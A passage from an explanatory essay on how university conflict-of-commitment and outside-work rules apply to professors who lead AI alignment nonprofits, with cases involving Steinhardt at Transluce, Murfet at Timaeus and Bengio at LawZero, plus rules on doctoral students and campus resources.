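A university that employs someone less than half-time has a weak claim to control the rest of their time, and many part-time faculty have a main job elsewhere. A hospital lawyer who teaches one course shouldn't need a chancellor's permission to practise law. The exemption is harder to defend for a well-known professor who drops to 49 per cent but keeps the title, the laboratory and the students, because the department then has less information about the professor's outside work even as that work increases.

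The professor would still have to keep outside work from interfering with any remaining duties and follow any limits that a research funder sets on outside work or effort. At UCLA, these faculty need the chair's permission to involve students in outside work, and the rule on grant proposals still applies. Under UCSF's *Issuance of Revised APM 025 effective 7-1-24* (2023), such faculty don't use the online tracking system for outside work, but they must tell the campus ethics office directly about any paid or unpaid appointments at outside universities and research institutes. Someone with a formal research post at a nonprofit may have to make that disclosure.

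Dropping below a 50 per cent appointment can be expensive. The University of California generally reserves full health benefits and membership of its pension plan for people with appointments of at least half time, so a professor who goes from 50 to 49 per cent could lose far more than the small cut in salary. A young nonprofit may not have a comparable pension plan. A professor considering this would also benefit from written answers on whether the reduction is temporary and how it affects tenure.

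| Route at the University of California | Limit on outside days | Approval and annual report | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid sabbatical | 39 or 48 a year | Required | May have to return or repay salary |
| Unpaid leave | None | Required | All salary; students and grants may need new leaders |
| Half-time appointment | 182 weekdays at most, with no summer salary | Required | Half the salary; university work may not shrink to match |
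| Appointment below 50% | None | Not required | More than half the salary, and possibly benefits |
| Resignation | None | Not required | The post itself |

### Steinhardt and Transluce

The first Form 990 for Transluce, whose legal name is Clarity AI Research Inc., covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes data from these returns, lists Steinhardt as president and chief executive, working an average of 40 hours a week, with $162,500 in pay and $6,292 in other compensation.

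Steinhardt's pay suggests that the 40-hour figure was meant seriously, although people often enter that number on forms without thinking. His base pay was within two per cent of that of Sarah Schwettmann, the co-founder and chief scientist, who is also listed at 40 hours. If Transluce paid him for the whole 31 weeks, his annual rate was about $273,000. The organisation listed its two other directors at three hours and one hour a week, so it did not enter the same hours for everyone.

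The return covers a period from after Berkeley's spring semester ends to about the end of the autumn semester, which is roughly 12 weeks of summer and 19 weeks of term. The table below gives the most weekday time that a Berkeley professor could have spent on outside work in that period under different arrangements. It assumes an academic-year appointment, no summer salary, an eight-hour day and no special approval for extra days.

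| Arrangement in autumn 2024 | Summer days | Term days | Average hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, one outside day a week | 60 | 19 | 20 |
| Full time, the whole year's 39 days used by December | 60 | 39 | 26 |
| 50% appointment | 60 | 57 | 30 |
| Unpaid leave for the semester | 60 | 95 | 40 |

A full-time professor without extra days could not have averaged 40 hours a week within the limit. Working 40 hours a week from the start of the semester would have used up the year's allowance in the eighth week, around mid-October. But a single semester of unpaid leave would have covered everything in the return.

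Other arrangements would also fit. An appointment below 50 per cent has no limit on days of outside work. A 50 per cent appointment allows about 24 weekday hours of outside work per week during term, and the remaining 16 hours could have come from evenings and weekends, which a part-time professor can reasonably count as time not committed to the university. Berkeley could also have approved more than 39 days.

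Public descriptions of Steinhardt's Berkeley job don't show which arrangement he had. SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), an April 2025 profile on a Singapore government site for an AI conference, calls him an associate professor in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences. Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a fundraising page for the nonprofit, describes him as running an academic AI safety group at Berkeley. People on leave keep their titles, so the first description is compatible with any of the arrangements. The second fits a reduced appointment slightly better, at least if Berkeley makes professors on leave hand over their students as UCSF does. But it is weak evidence, because a page for donors wouldn't need to explain who formally supervises whom.

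According to the return, no outside organisation paid Transluce's officers for their work at Transluce. If that is right, Berkeley wasn't paying part of Steinhardt's salary for running the nonprofit, as it might under a joint appointment.

The return for 2025 will be more informative because it covers a full calendar year, including a spring semester. If it again lists 40 hours a week, one semester of leave won't explain the figure. Steinhardt would have needed leave in both semesters, a much smaller appointment or approval for a very large number of extra days. An associate professor at the University of California ordinarily has tenure, so he would have been eligible for leave of more than a year. The extended deadline for the 2025 return passed in mid-November 2026, but the latest return on Siviq is for 2024.

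A public records request might settle the question sooner. UC Santa Cruz treats its professors' annual reports of outside work as open to public inspection. If Berkeley does the same, anyone could ask for the report covering July 2024 to June 2025, which should list the post at Transluce and the time spent on it. If no report exists, the reason would be unclear, since a professor with an appointment below 50 per cent doesn't have to file one. The university also publishes its employees' gross pay by name. A sharp fall in pay in one year would suggest leave or a reduced appointment, but wouldn't show which.

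Nothing public shows that Steinhardt broke a rule, since several permitted arrangements fit the return.

### Murfet and Timaeus

Murfet resolved the problem by leaving academia for Timaeus in early 2025. He already knew the organisation well. In February 2024, while at Melbourne, he co-authored a paper with Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, on how small language models learn in distinct stages. Joint papers are ordinary academic collaboration, so this one doesn't show that he had a dual role at the time.

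Murfet doesn't appear to have said publicly that Melbourne's rules on outside work influenced his decision to leave. They may have, since a full-time research director needs far more than a day a week, but he might also have left under looser rules because he preferred to do one job instead of two.

Resigning has advantages over taking leave that are easy to miss in the rules on leave. The department can hire a permanent replacement straight away, whereas a professor on leave keeps the post, and the person covering their work has a contract that ends when the leave does. Students know that they need a new supervisor, instead of waiting a year to find out. The nonprofit's board doesn't have to worry each spring about whether its research director will be called back. But the professor takes on the risk that these other people would have carried. Murfet, for example, would have no university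 post to return to if Timaeus lost its funding.

A professor in California who wanted the same job could ask for leave first, since nonprofit service counts as good cause. Under UCSF's approach, however, the university is supposed to refuse if the professor admits to wanting the leave to see whether they prefer the new job. A sensible policy would probably allow one such year openly. The department would at least know that it might need to hire, and a professor who came back after a year of running a research team would have learned something useful.

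Universities often give former professors, including those who resigned, an unpaid honorary title that lets them finish supervising a student or keep using the library. The title brings few duties, so a conflict of commitment is unlikely, but readers who see it on a paper may think the person still works for the university.

### Professors who took leave for AI companies

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud from January 2017 to September 2018 while on sabbatical, then returned to Stanford. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had planned to stay for one year but stayed for two, and returned to Texas in 2024.

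Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won a 2005 race for self-driving cars, began working at Google while on sabbatical and gave up his tenured post in 2011 to stay with the company.

Li and Aaronson were each away for about two years or less, within the period that Utah treats as normal. Both joined companies that could carry on without them, and Aaronson could finish his safety work at OpenAI and return. Thrun was building up Google's self-driving car project, which was far from finished when he resigned. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a professor who takes leave to do research can have some confidence of coming back, while one who leaves to start an organisation has to find and train a successor within the same two years.

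Some professors do both jobs at once. Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025 while also working at OpenAI. The class met on Thursdays from 3:45 to 6:30 pm (Barak, 2025, *CS 2881R*). Even with preparation and marking, such a course could fit into a day or two a week, which is about how much a half-time professor in California would have to work for the university after using every permitted outside day. But Barak was an employee at OpenAI, and could keep his Thursday afternoons free more easily than someone responsible for the whole organisation.

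## Agreements between a university and an outside institute

Professors on leave or reduced appointments do less university work, which gives them time for a nonprofit. In a joint appointment, the university agrees to count some of the professor's work for the nonprofit as part of the university post.

### How a joint appointment works

Suppose a university and an alignment nonprofit agree to share a professor who earns $150,000 for the academic year and teaches four courses. The professor will spend 60 per cent of the year's 195 weekdays (117 days) on university work and 40 per cent (78 days) directing research at the nonprofit.

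Each institution could employ the professor part time, but it is usually simpler for the university to remain the only employer, pay the whole salary and bill the nonprofit for $60,000 plus its share of pension and insurance costs. The professor then keeps the benefits of a full-time job.

Teaching is harder to divide. Forty per cent of four courses is 1.6, so the parties have to round. A professor who drops one course does 75 per cent of the normal teaching in 60 per cent of the time. Dropping two leaves the department short, because the professor then does only 50 per cent of the normal teaching. The department can use the nonprofit's $60,000 to hire replacement lecturers if the agreement sends the money to the department rather than the university's general budget. The agreement should also specify how many doctoral students the professor will supervise.

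If the department reviews only the work it can see, the professor will look 40 per cent less productive than a full-time colleague. The agreement can require the nonprofit to report on the professor's work each year, and it can specify whether a widely used software tool counts towards promotion in the way a paper does. It should also name the person who decides when both employers want the professor's time in the same week.

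The clause on how the arrangement ends may be the most important. If the nonprofit runs out of money in January, either the university pays the rest of the $60,000 or the professor takes a pay cut. Departments assign courses months ahead, so the professor may have no teaching to go back to until the autumn. A fixed term with six months' notice would give both sides time to prepare.

### Why agreed work stops counting as outside work

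A joint appointment makes the professor's work at the nonprofit on the 78 agreed days part of the university job, so a professor who stayed away on those days would be neglecting it.

Collective agreements in Quebec reflect this distinction. Université de Sherbrooke (2023) covers outside professional activities in one article of its agreement with professors, and unpaid leave and loans of service in the next. In a loan of service, an employer lends someone to another institution. The *Convention collective de travail* of UQAT, a public university in western Quebec, has categories for replacement and visiting professors on loan, and a separate form for declaring outside activities.

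In the example, any day the professor works for the nonprofit beyond the agreed 78 counts as outside work. If the agreement left California's usual allowance of 39 outside days unchanged, the professor could spend 117 term days at the nonprofit. A half-time professor could spend the same number of days there, but on half the salary. A careful university would therefore reduce the allowance or bar the professor from using it for the same nonprofit.

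The agreement does not reduce bias, because a professor who tests the nonprofit's software in a university laboratory has the same interest in a good result whether or not the nonprofit work is an assigned duty.

The University of California follows the same reasoning in making an exception for outside appointments covered by a campus agreement, but the exception is narrow. The agreement must be "for the activity", so a general agreement to exchange students with a nonprofit presumably wouldn't cover a professor who directs its research. The exception also appears only under appointments, and executive positions are listed separately without one. Since the stricter category applies when an activity fits two, a chief executive could need approval even with an agreement in place. The chief executive's best argument against this is that work the campus has assigned isn't an outside activity.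 It would be easiest to include the approval in the agreement.

### Bengio's posts in Montréal

For most of his career, Bengio has been both a professor and the director of a research institute. He joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993 and founded the laboratory that became Mila, now an independent nonprofit that brings together researchers from the Université de Montréal, McGill University and other institutions. In 2016, he also became scientific director of IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium.

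Bengio gave up his directorships at IVADO and Mila in March 2025. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) announced the first change on 25 March, and Mila (2025) announced the second on 28 March. Bengio explained that his new work on AI safety needed a great deal of time, which was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of directing Mila. This was effectively a conflict of commitment, although it involved his duties at an institute rather than the university, and he resolved it by giving up the post.

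| Institution | Current role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Université de Montréal | Full professor of computer science | On the faculty since September 1993 |
| Mila | Founder and Scientific Advisor | Since 28 March 2025; previously Scientific Director |
| IVADO | Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director | Since March 2025; previously Scientific Director |
| LawZero | Co-President and Scientific Director; board member | Launched 3 June 2025; board announced January 2026 |
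| CIFAR | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Since 2018 or 2019 |

The dates of the chair are uncertain because one part of Bengio's website gives 2019 as the year he took it up, while another lists a $1.25 million chair from 2018 to 2023. Mila and LawZero both list the chair as current, so CIFAR has probably renewed it. The website also has an outdated list that still gives his title as scientific director of Mila.

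After stepping down, he remained on IVADO's scientific and international committees, co-led its research group on AI safety and alignment, and was helping to organise a series of events on language models. He also stayed on Mila's scientific council and continued to supervise dozens of master's and doctoral students as part of his university job. His Mila directory entry, *Yoshua Bengio*, listed eight doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers in November 2026. Four of the doctoral students appear to have a different principal supervisor. If the list is complete, he has far fewer students than in early 2025, which would be a sensible way to make time for LawZero.

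LawZero began as a project inside Mila. It launched publicly with more than 15 researchers and with Bengio as president and scientific director. LawZero (2025) listed the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences among its donors during the incubation period, and called Mila its current "operating partner". Neither organisation explains the term in its announcements. An operating partner might run the payroll, provide offices or share computing power, and each of these would create a different relationship.

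By January 2026 Bengio shared the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who is also executive director. Judging by their titles, Ramadori probably handles most of the administration, the kind of work Bengio had just given up at Mila. But as co-president and a board member, Bengio still has more responsibility than a research director would.

### What the Université de Montréal's rules cover

The Université de Montréal's conflict-of-interest regulation (10.23) comes with directives for applying it and a form for declaring interests. *Conduite responsable en recherche* (2020), IVADO's guide to the main rules at the university and two affiliated institutions, describes a conflict of interest as a situation in which someone risks altering their judgement, neglecting an obligation or favouring a personal interest. The risk of neglecting an obligation is much of what American universities call conflict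 of commitment, so a professor in Montréal may have to declare as a conflict of interest a role that a professor in California would report under a separate policy.

The guide also counts nonfinancial interests, including values and personal relationships. A founder of an alignment nonprofit who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the nonprofit's method might prevent it, has a strong interest in the method even without a salary. LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* says that he decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing such risks. That commitment is an admirable reason to found a nonprofit, and it is also a nonfinancial interest under the guide.

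According to the guide, identifying a conflict is not an accusation. The home university manages each professor's declaration, and IVADO can't do so in its place. If IVADO's staff notice a possible conflict, its management reminds the professor in writing of their obligations and can contact the professor's department. Some institutions require certain categories of employee to submit a declaration every year. Under this approach, a professor could be scientific director of a nonprofit as long as they declared the role and the university could manage any resulting conflicts.

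It is unclear how well declarations work. In 2006 Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the Université de Montréal, and Chris MacDonald of Saint Mary's University examined the conflict-of-interest policies of 13 leading Canadian research universities. Most dealt almost entirely with financial interests, and many were hard to read. In *Conflits d'intérêts au sein de l'université* (2008), Williams-Jones wrote that many professors probably didn't know their university had a policy. His own university presented its policy only through a formal procedure, the annual declaration. The university may well have improved since then, and IVADO's guide links to an online course that Williams-Jones taught on the subject.

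Declaring an outside role also doesn't give a professor time to do it. Collective agreements normally cover leave, relief from teaching and limits on outside work, and the professors' union at the Université de Montréal, SGPUM, negotiates one with the university. Its members approved a settlement by 78.4 per cent in February 2024, according to *Conventions collectives négociées récemment* (2024), a bulletin from CAUT, the national association of university teachers. Neither that bulletin nor IVADO's guide gives a number of days that the university's professors may spend on outside work.

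Rules at nearby institutions give some idea of what is normal in the city. HEC Montréal is a business school affiliated with the university, but it sets its own rules. Its *Politique relative aux activités professorales* (2016) limits professors to an average of one day a week on professional activities for public bodies or private companies. It isn't obvious that an independent nonprofit is either, so a professor could argue that the limit doesn't apply to one, but the argument is weak because nonprofit work takes just as much time. McGill University's consulting rules cover unpaid as well as paid work. Under these rules, McGill also expects academic staff to declare books or software that take up a significant part of their time and have no direct link to their university duties.

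If Bengio had a limit like HEC Montréal's, and all of his LawZero work counted towards it, he would have about 48 days a year to direct the science and share the presidency. That would be very tight. But there are at least three ways in which he could do more:

- the university could have lent part of his time to LawZero or relieved him of teaching;
- he could be on partial or full leave;
- the university could treat much of the research as his own academic work.

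Full leave fits least well with Mila's description of Bengio as supervising students in his role as a professor, though Mila wrote that two months before LawZero's launch. The last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. Mila's directory lists a paper proposing it among Bengio's publications. A professor who works on the theory of Scientist AI is doing ordinary research, but if LawZero's engineers then use the result, it is hard to say which institution his time should count toward. Only a written agreement could settle that, along with who owns the code.

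No agreement between the Université de Montréal and LawZero appears to be public, and the announcements about LawZero don't mention one. Universities rarely publish agreements about individual professors, so one may still exist. Mila's ties to the university wouldn't automatically extend to LawZero, which began at Mila but is a separate organisation. Nothing in the record suggests that Bengio has broken a rule.

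### When the overseers are connected

An institution can also have a conflict of interest, when its own interests or those of its leaders could bias a decision it is supposed to make fairly. IRSC's *Conflits d'intérêt institutionnels* (2004) reports on a workshop about the problem at Canada's federal health research funder. Susan Sherwin, a philosopher who led the planning committee, said the funder cared about the problem because its mandate was to encourage research, make sure it was ethical and help to commercialise it. Staff who have to promote a project and also enforce the rules on it may be tempted to enforce them leniently.

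In Montréal, LawZero and Mila are linked through their leadership. LawZero (2026) announced a board of six that includes Bengio and Valérie Pisano, the president and chief executive of Mila, LawZero's operating partner. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* reports nearly $2 million in donations for Bengio's work on AI safety and policy. It also presents the launch of LawZero as one of Mila's achievements, so Mila's reputation now depends partly on LawZero's success.

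There is a good case that this is sensible coordination. Mila and LawZero work in the same city and will often want the same engineers, computing power and donors. Pisano knows what Mila promised during the incubation and can spot early if the two are about to compete. Pisano would also be among the first to hear if Bengio's work at LawZero was leaving Mila's students without supervision. The other four board members, including the chair, Maria Eitel, hold no announced post at Mila, so they could outvote Pisano and Bengio together. Heads of nonprofits also commonly sit on their own boards.

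The clearest argument against this arrangement is that Pisano has a duty to get a good price for both Mila and LawZero when they negotiate with each other. Suppose Mila provides services that would cost LawZero $700,000 elsewhere. If Mila charges $500,000, it subsidises LawZero with money it could have spent on its own researchers, and if it charges $900,000, LawZero's donors subsidise Mila. Fundraising creates a harder conflict. LawZero's board planned to make it a priority for 2026, and a foundation with $5 million for AI safety in Montréal might choose between the two organisations.

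The usual remedy for a conflict is to step aside. IVADO requires committee members to declare a conflict, have it recorded in the minutes and leave the room for the discussion and the vote. Williams-Jones argues that a person with a serious conflict should withdraw from the decision completely, not just disclose the conflict. If Pisano and Bengio both withdrew from LawZero's decisions about Mila, four people could still decide. LawZero took advice on its governance from a law firm and two consultancies, so it may well have a recusal rule.

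Stepping aside works for contracts, which come to a vote, but does little for questions that never reach a board, such as whether Bengio's students see him often enough or whether a Mila engineer should help LawZero for a month. Addressing those requires people to be willing to complain, and most of those who could have reasons to stay on good terms with him. He founded Mila, and its current scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, is his former student. CIFAR funds his chair and has had him as a senior fellow since 2004.

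However, the Université de Montréal, not either nonprofit, is responsible for deciding whether he meets his duties as a professor, and Pisano's seat on LawZero's board doesn't change that. The connection between Mila and LawZero is therefore a larger problem for their dealings with each other than for oversight of his professorship.

The university has its own interest, though. Bengio was the lead applicant for a $93.6 million federal grant, which he describes as the largest the university had ever received. A dean would hesitate to tell such a professor to cut back. Since nobody owns shares in LawZero, the university's interest is mostly in prestige and future grants, which the policies in the 2006 study tended to overlook.

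Williams-Jones also points out that institutional arrangements can make a conflict likely or even unavoidable without anyone having acted unethically. That seems right for Montréal, where one researcher, Bengio, helped build most of the AI institutions. Excluding everyone connected to him from LawZero's board would have meant losing people who understand the work. A better remedy would be for the university to commission a review of the arrangement from someone outside the department and publish a short summary of the result. HEC Montréal already lets the public consult its register of researchers' conflict-of-interest declarations, so a Montréal institution can be this open without much difficulty.

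### Could an untenured professor get the same arrangement?

The director of an institute doesn't have to be a full professor. When Bengio stepped down at Mila, Laurent Charlin, an associate professor at HEC Montréal who also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, served as interim director. According to Mila (2025), Larochelle, who took over that September, is an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal and came from Google's AI laboratory in the city. Adjuncts usually owe a university very little time, so Larochelle can direct Mila with little risk of a conflict of commitment.

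An assistant professor would find it harder to found a nonprofit the way Bengio did. Bengio made time for LawZero partly by handing two directorships to other people. An assistant professor seldom has directorships to hand over, so the time would have to come from teaching or research, both of which the university will judge when it decides on tenure. Donors also gave money to LawZero while it was still a project at Mila, and its launch announcement relied heavily on Bengio's name. Few institutes would incubate an assistant professor's nonprofit on the same terms.

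The University of California's exception doesn't limit campus agreements to tenured professors. An assistant professor could ask for one that paused the tenure clock, counted papers from the nonprofit toward tenure and guaranteed a return to full pay. The university would have less reason to agree than it would with a tenured professor, because it wouldn't yet have decided whether to keep the assistant professor. Money could partly make up for the assistant professor's lack of reputation, since a department might welcome a nonprofit that paid 40 per cent of the salary for two years.

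The risk would still be greater for an assistant professor than for a full professor. If the nonprofit failed after those two years, a full professor would return to their old job, while an assistant professor would face a tenure decision, perhaps with no colleagues left at the nonprofit to explain two years of work. For most assistant professors, an agreement to work for a fixed term as a researcher at an established nonprofit would be safer than one to found their own.

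## Students, university resources and the dispute over dual roles

An agreement between a university and a nonprofit can divide a professor's time without settling whether the professor's doctoral students may also work for the nonprofit. Many students would like to, because the nonprofit may have engineers and computing power that their department lacks. Students who want a career in AI safety also know that their supervisor could offer them a job.

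### The student rule

At the University of California, a professor who teaches, assesses or supervises a student, or expects to, needs the department chair's written approval before involving that student in outside professional work. The rule applies even if both are unpaid. Involvement means any "substantive activity", which excludes attending a nonprofit's public talk but probably includes spending a week cleaning its data. The professor must also make sure that the work doesn't interfere with the student's studies, and must not let it affect how they judge the student elsewhere.

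This wording comes from the 2022 draft. The University of California's letter issuing the final policy doesn't list the student rule among its main changes, and UCLA restates in its 2025-26 memo that the chair must approve. At UC Santa Cruz and UC Merced, the dean decides instead. Both campuses ask for requests at least 45 days before the student starts. Merced also applies the rule during the summer and while a professor is on unpaid leave.

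The student rule covers more activities than the approval rule for outside roles. A professor can advise a nonprofit without permission, but needs permission to involve a student in that work. However, the student rule applies to the professor's own outside activity, not to everything the organisation does. If a professor comments on a nonprofit's papers twice a year and the nonprofit hires one of their students for an unrelated team, the student arguably hasn't joined the professor's activity. A professor who is the nonprofit's chief executive can't make that argument, because their outside activity is running the whole organisation.

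MIT's *Conflict of interest* illustrates the concern with a thesis adviser who asks a student to join the adviser's start-up before graduating. How the outside work goes could influence the adviser's assessment of the thesis in either direction. MIT requires students to disclose outside work in writing to several people, including their research supervisor. Here the supervisor has the conflict, so disclosure to the department's graduate officer matters more.

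### An internship that becomes a thesis chapter

Suppose a third-year doctoral student spends 12 weeks of the summer at a nonprofit that their supervisor runs. The student develops a method for detecting when a language model is withholding information, and wants to make it the second chapter of their thesis.

Under the systemwide rule, the professor needs approval before the internship starts. The rule doesn't mention theses, so a chair could approve the plan. But the ban on letting outside work affect the student's assessment would then be very hard to follow, because the chapter the professor has to judge is the outside work. If the chapter shows that the nonprofit's existing software misses most concealment, the professor has to decide whether a result that embarrasses their own organisation is good enough for a doctorate.

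Two campuses have more detailed rules for graduate students, and they treat this internship differently.

| Rule | Who decides | Work that overlaps with the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Systemwide policy | Department chair | Not mentioned |
| Santa Cruz and Merced | Dean | Not mentioned |
| Santa Barbara | Graduate dean or a three-person committee, as well as the approval above | Allowed after disclosure, sometimes with conditions |
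| San Diego | Department chair or a faculty designee | Normally not allowed |

At UC Santa Barbara, students must disclose certain research arrangements, including research related to their thesis, with a private entity in which their adviser has a financial interest. The campus defines "financial interest" to include any position as an officer or manager, so even an unpaid chief executive has one. A "private entity" is any non-governmental body that isn't on the university's list of exempt organisations, so an alignment nonprofit would usually count.

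If the graduate dean sees little risk to the student, the department chair, the student and the adviser sign a statement saying so. Otherwise the committee can impose conditions, such as limiting the length of the internship, requiring the student to do all the work on campus, or replacing the adviser on the thesis committee. It can also add an "oversight member" from a different department in a related field. Another option is to make the adviser give up the financial interest, which is simple for someone with shares to sell but would require a nonprofit's chief executive to resign.

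UC San Diego's *COI for Graduate Students/ Postdoctoral Scholars* bars students by default from working, training or doing thesis research at a company in which their adviser has a significant financial interest, which again includes any management post. The chair can make an exception with safeguards, such as a thesis co-chair who has no interest in the company. Another listed safeguard is that the thesis doesn't overlap with the company's mission. The internship in the example wouldn't meet that condition, so the chair could allow it only by accepting other safeguards or deciding that a nonprofit isn't a "company".

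Santa Barbara's approach suits alignment nonprofits better because the overlap is usually what makes the internship useful, and most of these organisations want to publish what they find. San Diego's rule better protects against a student's topic gradually narrowing to whatever the nonprofit needs next. An oversight member can notice this too, but only if they read the student's work regularly rather than just attending the final examination.

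Publication terms need to be settled before the internship starts. If the nonprofit is testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, the student may have to wait for the company's consent to publish the dissertation chapter. A wait of unknown length could outlast the funding of a student who has only a year left. UC Santa Barbara accepts short delays so that sponsors can check for confidential data or patentable inventions, but it doesn't let outside funders decide what may be published.

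The University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Conflict of Interest Policy for Student Engagement in Faculty Enterprise* adds checks after the work has started. A monitor reports on whether the student is making normal progress and can discuss and publish the work freely. If there are concerns, the university can remove the student from the enterprise, and a professor who doesn't fix the problem could face charges of faculty irresponsibility.

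These procedures do little for students who don't want to intern at the nonprofit. A student who declines doesn't appear on any form, and may worry that the supervisor will give the better projects and references to those who accepted. A department could reduce that worry by telling every new student in the group, in writing, that they can refuse to work for the nonprofit, and by naming another professor they can talk to.

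### University space, staff and computing

The student in the example may also need the campus computing cluster. The University of California's code of conduct for faculty prohibits unauthorised use of university resources "on a significant scale for personal, commercial, political or religious purposes". The work of a nonprofit that studies concealment in language models doesn't clearly fit any of the four. But the university's ethical standards are broader and allow use of its resources only for activities on the university's behalf, with limited exceptions for personal use.

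Taking a short call from the nonprofit's accountant in a campus office is not a significant use of university resources. But a professor who has a departmental assistant book flights for the nonprofit's board is using time the university pays for to run another organisation. Running the nonprofit's experiments on the campus cluster without the university's agreement is the same kind of problem, even at night when the machines would otherwise be idle.

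The university's liability insurance and workers' compensation don't cover activities outside a person's university job. The nonprofit will probably need its own insurance in case a company sues over a leaked model or an intern is hurt in the nonprofit's office.

The line between university and nonprofit work is much harder to draw when both groups are studying the same question. Suppose a student uses 5,000 chip-hours on the campus cluster to test the concealment method for a paper from the university group. The group publishes the paper and its code, and the nonprofit builds the method into its software, which is fine because anyone else could have done the same. A month later, the professor asks the student to repeat the test on three more models, which the paper doesn't need but the nonprofit's next release does. The second set of runs is the nonprofit's work, but it looks the same as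 the first in the cluster's records.

A workable test is whether the university group would have run the experiment at that time and on that scale if the nonprofit didn't exist. Research grants often impose a stricter test. A federal grant, for example, can pay only for costs that benefit the funded project, so it can't pay for extra runs done for the nonprofit just because they are on the same subject.

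The test doesn't settle what to do about early access to results. If the professor tells the nonprofit's engineers about a result six months before publication, the nonprofit gets a head start over other laboratories without using a university machine. Researchers routinely share unpublished results with collaborators, so banning this would be excessive. A written collaboration agreement could state which results the two groups will share, who pays for which runs and who owns the code. It would also help with resources that the nonprofit lends to the university group, which may count as compensation to the professor.

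### The 2018 dispute over posts at AI companies

Computer scientists argued about many of these problems in 2018, when the outside organisations were companies. That July, Facebook (2018) announced that more professors were joining its AI research laboratory while keeping their university posts. It said this "dual affiliation" let people go on teaching and advising students, much as professors of medicine, law and business combine teaching with practice. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said these professors usually spent 20, 50 or 80 per cent of their time at the company (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2018). LeCun, who was also a professor at New York University, spent 80 per cent of his time at Facebook.

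Computer science professors Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros attacked dual affiliation in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), they argued that it harms students and holds back research and innovation. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, suggested that professors should at least split their time equally instead of giving 80 per cent to the company. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for university research through professorships, fellowships and grants.

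Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook that year, defended the arrangement. He spent most of his time at the company but still advised Berkeley students. He said Facebook's researchers chose their own topics, could publish results that reflected badly on the company, and spent less time seeking grants. Facebook said it avoided hiring too many people from any one department.

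Other institutions and researchers were just as divided. In *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018), Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, said his organisation didn't allow joint appointments because it wanted to set its own rules. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also worked at Google's DeepMind, said the main attraction was doing research full time "without the drain of other academic duties". This is an honest reason for taking such a post, but it partly supports the critics' point, because someone else at the university has to take on those duties.

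Facebook's comparison with medicine also has a weakness. A professor of surgery who operates at a teaching hospital trains students during the operations, but a professor who works at a company laboratory usually leaves the students on campus. An alignment nonprofit that takes the professor's students as interns is closer to the teaching hospital, but it needs the safeguards for students described above.

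### Do the objections apply to a nonprofit?

The case against dual affiliation depends on at least four claims: professors end up with divided loyalties, they neglect the students they supervise, the outside organisation takes over their research agenda, and the university loses teaching. Not all of these claims depend on the organisation making a profit.

The claim about loyalty mostly applies to leaders of alignment nonprofits too. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he wouldn't criticise a specific company in public unless it was doing something really bad, because a complaint could damage a wider relationship. A nonprofit's leader may have a similar reason to hold back if the nonprofit needs permission to test a company's next model, since a harsh article about the company could put that permission at risk. Harvard Medical School warns that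 even unpaid outside employment can affect a professor's judgement, through allegiance to the organisation. A founder probably feels more allegiance than an employee who joined for the computing power.

The claim about supervision still applies in full because it depends only on hours. A professor who spends 80 per cent of a 40-hour week on another organisation has eight hours left for the university. Meeting six doctoral students for an hour each leaves two hours for reading their drafts, teaching a course and everything else. Many professors work more than 40 hours a week, but so do many people who run nonprofits.

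There is better evidence about research agendas. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, identified 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time and had together written 77,847 papers. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, against 38 for the others. Most of that difference arose because companies attract stronger researchers, so Yue compared papers that the same person wrote with their university team and with their company team. After adjusting for field, the company papers still received between 12 and 44 per cent more citations, depending on the method.

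Company involvement also made a paper more likely to be about engineering or language processing and less likely to apply AI to medicine, biochemistry or physics. So the critics seem to have been right that companies redirect research but wrong, at least judging by citations, that they make it less influential. But a researcher may take their most promising idea to the team with the most computing power, and the company would then get credit for the idea. Citations also don't measure how the researcher's students got on.

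Yue attributes the extra citations to the resources that companies provide, and the effect was larger at companies that published more. A nonprofit with 20 staff and a modest computing budget probably offers a smaller gain. It has no product to influence the research, but some of its funders favour particular approaches to AI safety. The founder chose the research agenda and so can hardly complain of capture. The greater concern is for a student who joins the university group to study something else and finds that all the money and engineers are committed to the nonprofit's problem.

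The loss of teaching may be worse when a professor works for a nonprofit than for a company. Ariel Procaccia, then a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon, argued in BloombergQuint's *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You* that training doctoral students is the most distinctive part of a professor's job, because some of them become professors and train others. A company can compensate a department. When Google's DeepMind recruited seven Oxford academics in 2014, three of whom remained professors at the university, Google gave their departments at least £1 million, which could pay for much replacement teaching. Few alignment nonprofits could afford that. Some train researchers through fellowships, which helps the field but doesn't replace cancelled undergraduate courses.

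### What happens to students when AI professors leave

The largest study of the effect on students, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), looks at whether students went on to start companies. Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who took a job at a company or founded one between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept their posts. There was one departure in 2004 and 40 each in 2017 and 2018. Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and Berkeley lost the most.

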